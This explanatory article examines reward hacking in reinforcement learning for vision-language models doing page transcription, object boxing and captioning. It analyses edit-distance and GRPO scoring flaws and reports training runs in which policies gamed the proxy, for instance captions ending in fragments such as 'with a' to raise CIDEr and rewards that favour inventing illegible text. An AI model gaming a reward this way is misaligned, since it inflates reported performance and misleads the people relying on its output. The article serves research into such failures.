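# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning for perception tasks: graded scores, learned judges and pass-or-fail tests

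## How a perception model is trained on a computed reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and shifts toward whatever earned more. The reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when a flaw in the scoring lets the reward rise while the work it was supposed to measure gets no better or gets worse. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a well-known case in which a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

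Developers now use this kind of training on vision-language models, neural networks that take an image and a written instruction and reply in text. Much of it aims at perception, meaning tasks whose answer is visible in the image. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a visual task usually has a definite right answer, which a program can compare with the model's output. But the training maximises the formula used for that comparison, which is only a stand-in for correct perception, so automatic scoring can be less safe than it looks.

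### Three tasks

Transcribing a page produces the longest outputs. The input is a picture of the page and a short instruction. The output is one document in reading order, usually with running text in Markdown (plain text with light formatting marks), tables in HTML and formulas in LaTeX. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes OCRia-1, a model with four billion parameters that works this way. A dense page of tables can require thousands of tokens, the word fragments that such models write. Small errors matter because a value under the wrong column header becomes a wrong answer later, even though the table still looks well formed.

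To box a named object, a model takes an image and a description and outputs four numbers that give two opposite corners of a rectangle. In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on two versions of this task. In the first, the prompt describes one object and the model returns one box. In the second, object detection, the prompt lists several kinds of object and the model returns a labelled box for every instance it finds, or the word "None" if it finds none.

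Captioning has no single right answer, since two good captions of the same image may share few words. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) presents a small model from Alibaba that handles all three tasks, including captioning the figures in a document. Its reinforcement learning reward for captioning checks whether the model found the right figures and drew accurate boxes around them. The description of that reward mentions no term for the caption's wording.

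### Sampling, scoring and reinforcing

Reinforcement learning usually comes after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. OCRia-1, for example, was fine-tuned on 100,979 transcribed pages and then trained with reinforcement learning on 11,234. The model being trained is called the policy. It maps an image and a prompt to a probability distribution over outputs. The trainer samples outputs, called rollouts, from that distribution, so transcriptions of the same page differ somewhat from one rollout to the next.

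The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each input, the trainer draws a group of rollouts from the model, twelve per page for OCRia-1 and eight for Perception-R1, and a reward function scores each one. The trainer then adjusts the model's weights to make rollouts that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable, and draws a new group from the updated model. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to estimate the expected score, typically one about as large as the model being trained. GRPO uses the group average instead.

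The size of the push on rollout *i* is its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures how far they typically lie from the mean. In the basic version, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. The update therefore makes a transcription of several thousand tokens more or less likely as a whole, including the parts that did not affect its score.

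Dividing by σ can make a tiny difference in score count as much as a large one. Suppose four rollouts for one page score 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91. Their mean is 0.905 and their standard deviation is 0.005, so their advantages are −1, +1, −1 and +1. Four rollouts that score 0, 1, 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they get the same advantages. If the extra 0.01 in the first group came from a spacing habit that the formula happens to favour, the update reinforces that habit as strongly as it would reinforce a correct page over a worthless one.

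A score gap of 0.01 becomes an advantage gap of 2 only when nothing else in the group varies. If the first score were 0.60, the standard deviation would rise to about 0.13, and the gap between 0.90 and 0.91 would produce an advantage gap of about 0.08 instead of 2. The problem probably grows as training succeeds, because large errors disappear and the rollouts score nearly alike.

With pass-or-fail rewards, by contrast, the standard deviation in a group of a given size depends only on the number of successes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, write it as √(k(G−k))/G for k successes among G rollouts. With eight rollouts it is 0.5 for an even split, and its smallest value above zero is 0.33, for a single success or a single failure. Dividing by the standard deviation can therefore distort the relative weight of two such groups by a factor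 of about 1.5 at most. When all rollouts pass or all fail, the standard deviation is zero, and standard implementations set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. On a large collection of mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick put the share of these groups at 44 per cent for groups of eight.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) works out how badly graded rewards can go wrong in product recommendation. With a reward averaged over 40 people's choices, a list that matched one person's choice could earn the same advantage as a list that matched everybody's. One training run with such a reward diverged after about 850 steps. A run on a different model, with a control on output length, trained normally, so the paper treats the amplified advantage as a worst case rather than the typical outcome.

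Whether amplifying small reward differences does harm depends on what those differences consist of. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models a reward as true quality plus noise. In its experiments, dropping the division improved results where rewards were finely graded and noisy, and made little difference where they were exact zeros and ones. Small differences can also carry a consistent bias. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied text-to-image models whose outputs were scored by trained models. The scorers rated images from the same prompt almost equally, the division enlarged the gaps, and the images drifted toward oversaturated colours or an unnaturally dark style while the scores kept rising. Image generation is not a perception task, so this evidence applies only by analogy. Still, the paper's diagnosis suggests that shrinking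 the advantages slows the drift without removing the bias that sets its direction.

The obvious remedy is to leave out the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that prompts on which only a few rollouts succeed then count for less, although the model may learn the most from them. Another remedy is to treat nearly equal values as ties. *Learn from the Gap* (2026), which trains a model to box regions of an image, groups rollouts whose advantages differ by less than 0.0001. But a tolerance on advantages would not treat the two values in the example above as tied, because the division has already pushed them 2 apart.

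OCRia-1's reward is a sum of thirty-four terms. Rangapur and colleagues report that a term with a small weight can dominate if it varies a lot within the group, while a heavily weighted term that barely varies rarely affects the ranking. In one of their runs, the term for text formatting became the largest contributor within ten steps, and the table scores got worse. Normalising each term separately caused another problem, because it gave the penalties as much influence as the qualities they were meant to protect. The policy then avoided the penalty for excess formatting by no longer writing any formatting marks. A revised scheme, which sets a minimum for the standard deviation, looked better on stored rollouts, but they have not trained a model with it.

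GRPO also penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began. Its objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which is zero when they assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as those probabilities diverge. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's coefficient to 0.04, as did the developers of Perception-R1 and OCRia-1. Shen and colleagues used 0.04 for locating a single object and zero for object detection. They observed reward hacking in object detection, but their report does not establish that the missing penalty caused it.

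The KL penalty depends on how far the trained model's output probabilities move from the reference model's, regardless of whether the change is a real improvement or an exploit. An exploit that needs only a few altered tokens therefore incurs little penalty.

### Program or trained model, graded or pass-or-fail

Rewards differ in what computes them and in how finely they score the output. The literature calls a reward verifiable if a fixed program computes it from the output and a known answer, while a learned reward comes from a trained model. Either kind can be graded, with many values between worst and best, or pass-or-fail.

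| | Graded | Pass-or-fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed program | similarity of two texts by edit distance; overlap of two boxes | whether the output follows the required format; whether a given cell stands under a given header |
| Trained model | a scoring model's rating of an image | a judge model's choice between two outputs |

Edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another, is therefore both verifiable and graded. The same is true of intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they cover together, and of TEDS, which compares two tables as trees of rows and cells. Bay and Yearick, writing about mathematics, describe the verifiable reward as usually a one or a zero, but *TeleOCR* (2026), a paper on documents, applies the word "verifiable" to edit similarity and TEDS, which take fractional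 values. The phrase "verifiable rewards" in a report on page transcription therefore does not necessarily mean that the training used yes-or-no tests.

A reward is verifiable if anyone who reruns the program on the same output and the same reference answer will get the same number, but it may still not measure the right thing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, stress that verifiable signals are narrow, because a program that checks only a final answer gives the same reward to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess. In perception, the model might make that guess without using the image.

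Adding up pass-or-fail tests produces a graded reward. The public benchmark olmOCR-bench has 7,010 pass-or-fail tests for 1,403 pages, or about five a page. If the reward were the share of tests passed, it would move in coarse steps of 0.2 on a page with five tests. A single test could still decide the whole update when the rollouts agree on all the others. Unlike a change in edit distance, each step of 0.2 would correspond to one identifiable property of the page. Wang, Li and colleagues similarly use a trained judge to pick the better image in each pair, and they reward each image by the share of comparisons it wins.

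Real systems mix these types. Perception-R1 adds a format check, worth +1 or −1, to a graded accuracy score. Most of OCRia-1's thirty-four reward terms give partial credit, but one is a pass-or-fail test of whether a page with a table or chart yields an HTML table that a program can parse.

### What counts as reward hacking

Training maximises a reward that is a proxy for the result the designers want. Reward hacking occurs when a flaw in the proxy causes the reward to rise in a way that does not help the intended task, or harms it. Because the definition requires the flaw to cause the rise, several other problems that give a model a misleading score are not reward hacking.

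Random errors in the reference answers add noise to the reward but are hard to exploit. If a human transcriber occasionally mistyped a digit, the reward is slightly wrong on those pages, but no single habit would let the policy gain from all the errors. Systematic errors are easier to exploit. For example, a model wrote about 61 per cent of the reference transcriptions for OCRia-1's reinforcement stage, most of them from the page image alone. If such a model consistently left out footers, the policy could raise its reward by leaving them out too. Nothing suggests that this model had such a habit.

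A metric can also rank outputs badly when no model has been trained on it. Wang, Tian and colleagues call a reward misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference, and use "hacking" only when optimisation shifts probability toward outputs that benefit from that failure. A leaderboard that places a worse transcription above a better one therefore has a misspecified metric, even if no hacking has occurred. A flaw that hardly affects the ranking of existing systems may become serious once a policy is trained on the metric, because over thousands of rollouts the policy can find outputs that no earlier system produced.

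Overfitting means that a model does well on its training pages and poorly on new ones. Scoring the model on held-out pages reveals overfitting because the reward drops. It does not reveal reward hacking, because a habit that exploits the reward formula can earn undeserved reward on new pages too.

### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse and colleagues gave the idea a formal definition. Take two reward functions, and let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

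J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A pair of rewards is hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the value under one reward while decreasing it under the other. If no two policies have this property, the pair is unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must either clean a room or leave it, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because any change that raises the proxy raises it by at least 1, and neglecting the kitchen loses the owner at most 1. This guarantee fails if the robot can clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy and is worth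 1 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten scores only 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner. A transcription reward that ignores footers has the same weakness, since a policy can drop every footer, become slightly more accurate on the body text, and receive a higher reward.

By a general theorem, if a set of policies contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent on it. A set is open, roughly, if each policy's action probabilities can be changed slightly in every direction without leaving the set. The theorem holds because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward has a fixed direction of steepest increase in the space of those frequencies. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small change in the frequencies increases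 the policy's value under one reward and decreases it under the other.

Considering only good policies does not help, because Skalse and colleagues show that the set of all policies within a small margin of the best score still contains an open set. The same holds for nearly deterministic policies and, by the same reasoning, for policies within a cap on KL divergence from the reference model. If the policies instead form a finite list and their action frequencies do not all lie on one line, an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition on action frequencies as a correction. But training adjusts a vision-language model's probabilities continuously, so the model is not limited to a finite list of policies.

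The theorem does not strictly apply to a real training run. It covers finite environments and sets of policies in which any policy can be varied slightly in every direction, and a network with a few billion weights cannot represent every possible policy over every possible page image. But wherever the gradients of the proxy and the true objective point in different directions in the space of the network's weights, some small change to the weights still raises the proxy and lowers the true objective.

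So a proxy is guaranteed to be safe from hacking only if it orders all policies correctly. This applies to pass-or-fail tests too, since the theorem does not depend on how finely a reward scores. However, the theorem establishes only that a bad pair of policies exists, not whether training will ever move from one to the other or how much would be lost. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts outputs with a poor score and excellent quality, which do no harm if training never finds them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they call for experiments on when hacking occurs.

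Training on a hackable reward can go well. Yu and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model to transcribe pages, with edit distance as the main reward. On English pages, the normalised edit distance fell from 8.0 to 3.5 per cent, and the other text measures in their comparison also improved. Results on Chinese pages were mixed. Edit distance improved from 10.0 to 9.0 per cent, but BLEU, a score that counts matching short runs of words, dropped from 78.0 to 74.6. The training reward alone was therefore not enough to tell whether the Chinese transcriptions had improved, though BLEU is also a proxy and its fall does not prove that the policy exploited anything.

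## Scoring a page by edit distance, and what the score misses

Edit distance is a common graded reward for page transcription because it needs nothing except a reference text. To turn the distance into a score between 0 and 1, developers divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from one:

R = 1 − D(y, ŷ) / max(|y|, |ŷ|)

Here y is the reference, ŷ is the model's output, D is the edit distance between them, and the vertical bars stand for length in characters. Identical texts score 1, and a text in which every character must change scores 0.

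The reference "Rent 1,250" has ten characters, including the space and the comma. The output "Rant 1250" needs two edits, one to change the "a" to "e" and one to insert the comma, so it scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The output "Rent 7,250" needs one edit and scores 0.9. The second output scores higher even though its rent is wrong, because the formula gives every character the same weight.

### A wrong digit and a moved caption

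On a full page, one wrong character barely changes the score. Suppose the reference has 2,000 characters, including a table. One wrong digit in the table counts as one edit, so the page scores 1 − 1/2,000 = 0.9995.

Now suppose the model reads everything correctly but writes the caption after the neighbouring paragraph instead of before it. Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo (2025) point out in *Unit Test Rewards for Document OCR* that both places are valid, because a caption floats beside the main text. Edit distance still counts up to 240 edits, 120 to delete the caption from one place and 120 to insert it in the other, so the page scores about 0.88. The transcription with the wrong number therefore scores higher than the one with no mistakes.

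The table shows the advantages that GRPO would compute if four rollouts for this page combined the two differences in every possible way.

| Number in the table | Caption | Edits | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | as in the reference | 0 | 1.0000 | +1.004 |
| wrong | as in the reference | 1 | 0.9995 | +0.996 |
| right | other valid place | 240 | 0.8800 | −0.996 |
| wrong | other valid place | 241 | 0.8795 | −1.004 |

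This update would mainly teach the model where the reference puts its captions. It would also push the model toward the right digit, but 240 times more weakly. It would not teach the model to misread numbers, since right and wrong digits appear on both sides of zero. If the model learned only the caption rule and still got the number wrong half the time, its average reward on this page would rise from about 0.94 to 0.9998. The training curve would show a clear gain, although the model would read no better than before.

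Edit distance can also score a real ordering error higher than a harmless difference in order. Suppose the caption lands in the middle of a sentence, only 60 characters from its place in the reference. Deleting those 60 characters and reinserting them on the other side of the caption takes at most 120 edits, so the page scores at least 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the valid placement. Poznanski and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a caption that splits two passages which belong together.

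All of these numbers are derivations from the formula, and none comes from a training run.

### Text that nobody can read

Suppose 40 of the 2,000 characters on a page are illegible in the image, but the reference contains them. If the model leaves them out, its output is 40 edits from the reference and scores 0.98. If it invents a plausible phrase of the same length and gets half the characters right, its output is about 20 edits away and scores 0.99, so the score rewards fabricating text over omitting it.

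Even a wrong guess scores no worse than leaving the gap empty, as long as it is no longer than the missing text. At worst, every guessed character has to be replaced and any remaining ones inserted, which takes as many edits as filling an empty gap. A longer guess can score worse. A marker such as "[illegible]" scores about the same as an empty gap. Training on this reward therefore encourages a policy to guess whenever it has some information about the missing words, rather than mark them as illegible.

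Whether edit distance rewards fabrication depends on what the reference contains. If the reference has a blank or a marker at the damaged spot, a model that invents 40 characters there adds about 40 edits, while a model that also leaves a blank or marker adds none. The incentive to fabricate arises when the reference comes from a cleaner source than the image, as when developers damage a page artificially after recording its text. *TeleOCR* describes adding blur, shadows and distortion to about 120,000 samples in a supervised stage of its training. If such blur hides a word completely and the reference is left unchanged, the reference still contains the word.

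*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) proposes a reward with the opposite incentive. The model must transcribe clear characters and partly covered ones that a person could still recognise, but it must write a space for characters that are completely hidden. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has its "e" partly covered and its "ti" fully covered, and the desired output keeps the "e" but leaves a space for the "ti", although any reader could guess the missing letters. Such a reward needs references that record how legible each character is, which ordinary transcriptions do not.

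Finished models invent text where a page is unreadable. In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 transcription systems on 175 pages from the archives of the Uruguayan military dictatorship. They instructed the models that accept free-form prompts not to invent missing text and to insert a marker where text was unreadable. In one region with no recoverable text, most of the vision-language models wrote plausible words anyway. The words differed between models, which suggests that they came from language patterns the models had learned rather than from the image.

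The same models also replaced names of people and countries with other names, mostly where the original was perfectly legible. These errors barely changed the character error rate, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the correct text. On the 2,000-character page, replacing one six-letter surname with another adds at most six edits, which lowers the reward by at most 0.003.

Models do not always guess when they cannot read the text. *GlotOCR Bench* (2026) tested models on many writing systems, most of which they could not read. HunyuanOCR produced text in the wrong script in 68.2 per cent of cases and never returned an empty answer. dots.ocr produced the wrong script in 38.3 per cent and returned an empty answer in 42.1 per cent. Both studies tested finished models, so neither shows that an edit-distance reward caused the guessing. A model can also learn to guess in pretraining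 or by imitating reference transcriptions. The derivation shows only that this reward would not correct the habit and would often strengthen it.

### When every rollout is nearly right

Once most rollouts contain nearly all the text, the remaining edits come from misread characters and from differences in convention, such as spacing, markup and the order of floating elements. With differences in convention, the output doesn't match the reference but isn't wrong.

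Differences in formatting can easily affect the score more than misreadings do. Suppose the reference indents each of a table's 40 cells by two spaces in the HTML code, and the model writes no indentation. A browser displays the same table either way, but the difference adds 80 edits, as many as 80 misread digits would. Misreadings also vary from page to page, while the references indent the same way throughout, so every update that involves indentation moves the policy in the same direction. When the rollouts differ in little else, GRPO makes these updates larger by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy then learns to copy the references' formatting, and its reward rises without any improvement in reading.

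A consistent format can be useful, for example to a program that processes the transcriptions. In that case, learning the format is a real improvement, but in formatting rather than reading. It counts as reward hacking in the sense used here when the reward was supposed to measure reading and the format makes no difference to anyone.

*Diffusion Drafts, AR Verifies* (2026) guards against this by applying the markup normalisation of OmniDocBench, a public benchmark for page transcription, to both the output and the reference before computing the reward. The model then gains nothing from conventions that the benchmark ignores. However, normalisation removes only the differences that its rules cover, and a valid change in a caption's position is hard to express as a markup rule.

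Some evidence from training suggests that text scores bunch together. Rangapur and colleagues report that the content term in their reward barely varies within a group. They do not report how much of the remaining variation came from conventions, so the drift toward the reference's habits is still an inference.

### Formulas and tables as strings

Formulas make the problem worse, because LaTeX offers many ways to write the same expression. *The OLMOCR Project* (Poznanski, Lo and Soldaini, 2026) compares two transcriptions of one short formula, the first with an edit distance of 37.84 from the reference and the second with 9.33. These values appear to be percentages of the string's length, since the second transcription differs from the reference by seven characters out of 75.

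The first transcription nevertheless renders correctly. It puts braces around single-letter subscripts, reverses the order of a subscript and a superscript, and uses a different command to draw the bar over the x. These differences in the code hardly affect the printed formula. The second transcription copies the reference almost exactly but wraps the x in a command for ordinary text, which prints it upright instead of italic. In a test that compares the rendered symbols, the first transcription passes and the second fails. Although the printed error is small, edit distance ranks the two transcriptions in the wrong order.

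Their table example involves a more serious error. One output swaps two cells, so that a model's score of 0.4 appears in the column for its size, yet its edit distance is only 3.70. Another output applies bold type to each header cell instead of to the whole row. It looks the same as the reference when displayed, but its distance is 32.08. Both examples compare existing outputs, and neither involves a policy trained on the score.

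*OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the same kinds of error as a reason to use structural checks in reinforcement learning. A table may contain mostly correct text but arrange the cells wrongly, and a formula may closely match the reference as a string but have a different meaning or fail to render.

### The case for a graded score

Developers who use edit distance know most of these objections. They mainly argue that a model learns faster if the reward gives partial credit. *POCA* (2026), which trains models to draw legible text in images, rejected exact-match accuracy as a reward because it usually gives zero to partly correct text. When exact match would give every rollout zero, edit similarity can still score one at 0.60 and another at 0.55, so training can reinforce the better one.

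*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) uses an edit-distance reward for models that initially assign almost no probability to the right answer. Such a model could sample for a long time without once getting the answer exactly right. Researchers call a reward dense if it gives useful feedback on most attempts, and sparse if most attempts earn nothing.

The argument also applies to single elements of a page. Rangapur and colleagues object that under a pass-or-fail test "a nearly correct table and an absent one are worth the same". The objection is weaker when a page has many tests and the reward is the share that pass.

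Edit distance also saves work, because any page with a reference transcription can serve as training material and nobody has to decide in advance which facts on it matter. Poznanski and colleagues wrote that the hand-checked tests in their benchmark took hours to create and verify, though they later automated the process for training. Edit distance also catches errors that test writers did not think of, since getting any character of the reference wrong changes the score, if only slightly.

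### Adding paragraph count and reading order

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Parser*, tried to keep these benefits while giving structure more weight. They applied GRPO to a model with seven billion parameters, using 43,000 documents and no supervised stage beforehand. Their reward first pairs the paragraphs of the output with those of the reference, using an algorithm that finds the best one-to-one matching. It then adds three terms with equal weight:

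R = R_dist + R_count + R_order

R_dist is the average edit similarity of the matched pairs. R_count is 1 − |N − N̂| / N, where N is the number of paragraphs in the reference and N̂ the number in the output. R_order is one minus the share of the N(N − 1)/2 possible paragraph pairs that appear in the wrong order. Each term equals 1 for a perfect page, giving a total score of 3.

With matching, a caption in a different place still pairs with the caption in the reference, so its position does not lower the edit term and lowers the order term only a little. The next table shows several cases for a page with ten paragraphs, counting the heading and the caption. In these cases the edit term is an average over matched pairs, as the paper describes, so a missing paragraph does not lower it.

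| Output | R_dist | R_count | R_order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong digit in a paragraph of 200 characters | 0.9995 | 1 | 1 | 2.9995 |
| Caption moved past three paragraphs, still a valid place | 1 | 1 | 0.933 | 2.933 |
| One illegible paragraph left out | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| The same paragraph invented, half its characters right | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 2.95 |
| Only the heading transcribed | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 2.1 |

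The wrong digit still scores higher than the moved caption, because only one order counts as correct in the order term. Inventing text for an illegible paragraph still scores higher than leaving the paragraph out, and even if every invented character were wrong, the two would tie at 2.9. The count term detects missing and extra paragraphs but does not measure their content. It also misses a split paragraph if the model merges two others, although the edit term would then drop because the pieces match poorly. The order term detects shuffled columns, but a single paragraph is always in order, which is partly why an output with only the heading scores 2.1 out of 3. A full transcription would still score higher, so this high score for the heading alone matters mainly on pages where the policy's full attempts are very poor.

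Wang and colleagues' training results are more favourable than these derivations. They compared rewards with one, two and three terms, and measured the average edit distance on OmniDocBench, where lower is better. On English pages, the model began at 0.220. Training on the edit term alone lowered this to 0.169, adding the count term lowered it to 0.159, and adding the order term as well lowered it to 0.141. On Chinese pages, the corresponding values were 0.265, 0.224, 0.200 and 0.197. Supervised training on the same number of documents reached 0.198 on English pages and 0.261 on Chinese pages.

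A better edit distance is weak evidence that a model trained on edit distance has improved, but other measures improved too. On the pass-or-fail tests of olmOCR-bench, the trained model scored 82.5 per cent, against 65.5 for the model it started from. Poznanski and colleagues list 82.4 for their own olmOCR 2, which they trained directly on tests of that kind. Despite the flaws above, the edit-distance reward produced a model that passed about as many structural tests as one trained to pass them. A flawed reward can still improve a model a lot while the model has large errors to fix.

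An earlier version of the work shows how an average can hide a decline. With the same reward and a smaller collection of documents, Wang and colleagues cut the edit distance for Chinese text from 0.236 to 0.156 and improved the table scores. But the edit distance for formulas on Chinese pages rose from 0.587 to 0.822. CDM, which compares the characters of the rendered formulas, also fell from 45.1 to 43.5. The decline showed up in edit distance itself, so it is not clear evidence that the model exploited a flaw in the reward. Formulas may have contributed too little to the total to matter. In the later version, the edit distance for formulas on Chinese pages improved from 0.530 to 0.434.

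### Scoring text, tables and formulas separately

The obvious response is to stop scoring the page as one string. *Reading or Reasoning?* (2026) computes separate rewards for text, formulas and tables, so that long stretches of plain text do not outweigh errors in formulas and tables. *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) criticises earlier training for relying on a single, mostly textual reward, and trains the successor to Infinity-Parser on eight tasks together. According to Rangapur and colleagues, Infinity-Parser2's training still scores full pages by edit distance.

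In the last of its four training stages, *TeleOCR* rewards text by edit similarity, tables by TEDS and formulas by CDM. Its model finds the regions of a page first and transcribes them separately, so the position of a caption does not affect the reward for its text. CDM also removes most of the penalty for writing the same formula in different LaTeX. But OmniDocBench computes its overall score from the same three measures, so the model's 96.87 there shows that this stage and the three before it together raised those measures, but does not measure what they leave out. *TeleOCR* attributes most of the remaining formula errors to a mismatch between how its model and the benchmark's annotators divide the page into regions, which would make much of the measured error a difference in convention.

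*DocPO* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate team at Tencent, tested the choice of reward more directly. The team trained a three-billion-parameter model on 612,000 cropped text blocks, tables and formulas. They scored text by edit similarity and tables by a version of TEDS that penalises structural errors twice as heavily as errors in a cell's content. A formula received zero reward if its LaTeX did not compile. Otherwise, 80 per cent of the reward depended on whether a language model judged the formula equivalent to the reference, and 20 per cent on edit similarity. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5 per cent of 200 pairs.

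They tested the model on OmniDocBench and on DocElemHard, their own collection of difficult elements. The last column shows results with an added method for sharpening the reward.

| Element and measure | Test set | Before reinforcement learning | Edit-distance reward | Reward for this element | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, edit distance (lower is better) | OmniDocBench | 0.0358 | 0.0238 | same reward | 0.0125 |
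| | DocElemHard | 0.0910 | 0.0330 | same reward | 0.0220 |
| Formulas, CDM | OmniDocBench | 92.61 | 92.86 | 93.93 | 94.70 |
| | DocElemHard | 86.69 | 85.89 | 87.69 | 92.88 |
| Tables, TEDS | OmniDocBench | 89.30 | 90.05 | 91.70 | 93.01 |
| | DocElemHard | 83.20 | 86.01 | 87.21 | 90.60 |

The formula rows are the most informative, because CDM was not part of the reward. Training on plain edit distance hardly raised the CDM score on OmniDocBench and lowered it by 0.8 points on the difficult formulas. We would expect this if the policy had learned to imitate the reference's LaTeX without reading formulas better. The evidence is weak, though, since the difficult set has only 480 formulas and the comparison does not show what changed in the outputs. For tables, by contrast, training on plain edit distance improved TEDS on both test sets, by 2.8 points on the difficult one, even though edit distance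 does not distinguish a misplaced cell from a misspelled one. The structural reward improved TEDS more.

The sharpening method is meant to separate nearly correct outputs, which otherwise get nearly equal scores. It raises each score to a power that grows from 1 toward 9 during training. At a power of 9, scores of 0.99 and 0.90 become 0.91 and 0.39. If all the scores in a group are very close to 1, sharpening has little effect on GRPO, because it widens the gaps between scores almost evenly and GRPO cancels this when it divides by the standard deviation. Sharpening matters when the group also contains a poor output, which would otherwise inflate the standard deviation and shrink the differences in advantage between the better outputs. With scores of 0.50, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, a power of 9 increases the gap in advantage between the best output and the second worst from 0.46 to 1.57.

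Sharpening preserves the ranking of outputs, including every mistake in it. On the 2,000-character page, raising the scores to the power of 9 would turn the 0.9995 for the wrong number into 0.996 and the 0.88 for the moved caption into 0.32. DocPO avoids that case by training on cropped elements, but within a text block a wrong digit still lowers the score no more than a missing comma does. Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that "proxy rewards can be gamed or miss subtle semantic nuances".

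## Captions and bounding boxes: exploitation seen in training

The objections to edit distance come mostly from analyzing its formula, but in image captioning and object detection, researchers have seen policies exploit a graded score during training. The captioning cases came first, years before GRPO.

### Captions that stop mid-phrase

CIDEr, a metric from 2015, scores a caption by how closely its wording matches captions that several people wrote for the same image. The scoring program lists every run of one to four consecutive words. It counts each run and multiplies the count by a weight, which is high for runs that appear in the captions of few images and low for runs that appear everywhere. "Clock tower" therefore weighs more than "with a". The weighted counts form a vector c for the model's caption and a vector s for each human caption, and the program computes their similarity:

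sim(c, s) = (c · s) / (|c| |s|)

CIDEr does this separately for each run length, then averages over the four lengths and over the human captions. A variant called CIDEr-D also limits the credit for repeating a phrase and lowers the score when a caption's length differs from the human captions' lengths.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, trained models directly on CIDEr-D. Their method samples a caption from the model and compares its score with the score of a second caption, generated by always picking the most probable next word. The update makes the sampled caption more probable if it scores higher than the second and less probable if it scores lower. On COCO, a public collection of photographs with five human captions each, this raised CIDEr from 90.9 to 106.3, and three other metrics also rose.

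Rennie and colleagues described a weakness of the method in an appendix. When the scoring ignored where a caption ended, fragments such as "with a" produced most of the gains, even though CIDEr-D has rules on length and repetition to prevent gaming.

In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a captioning model with the self-critical method and found that 46.4 per cent of its captions ended in fragments such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". One caption, "a tall building with a clock tower with a", scored 160.1. They then deleted the fragments and scored the captions again. The table also shows two versions of their remedy, described below. METEOR is a metric that matches single words and accepts synonyms.

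| Model | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | METEOR | Cut-off endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human captions only | 89.8 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 0% |
| Self-critical training | 101.8 | 31.2 | 24.6 | 46.4% |
| The same captions, fragments deleted | 96.1 | 30.3 | 23.9 | 0% |
| Training restricted to known four-word runs | 96.7 | 29.1 | 23.9 | 0% |
| Training restricted by a language model | 99.4 | 30.9 | 24.6 | 0% |

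Self-critical training raised CIDEr by 12.0 points, but deleting the fragments removed 5.7 of those. The remaining 6.3 points suggest that the training also improved the captions in other ways. On METEOR, however, the captions without fragments scored lower than those of the model trained only to imitate human captions, so the whole gain came from the fragments.

### Why an unfinished phrase earns score

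Suppose a caption is complete and the model adds "with a". This creates new runs, such as "tower with a". Let w be the weight of one new run, p the share of human captions that contain it, and S the caption's average similarity so far. If the vectors for the model's caption and the human captions all have length L, and w is small compared with L, the average similarity changes by about

(w² / L²) × (p − S/2)

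A match adds w² to the numerator of the similarity fraction. Any new run, matching or not, also makes c slightly longer, which increases the denominator. Adding a run therefore raises the score whenever p exceeds half of S. Published CIDEr-D scores are the similarity times 1,000, so a score of 101.8 means that S is about 0.1. At that score, the run needs to appear in only about one in twenty human captions, so a run that appears in one of five captions is well above the threshold.

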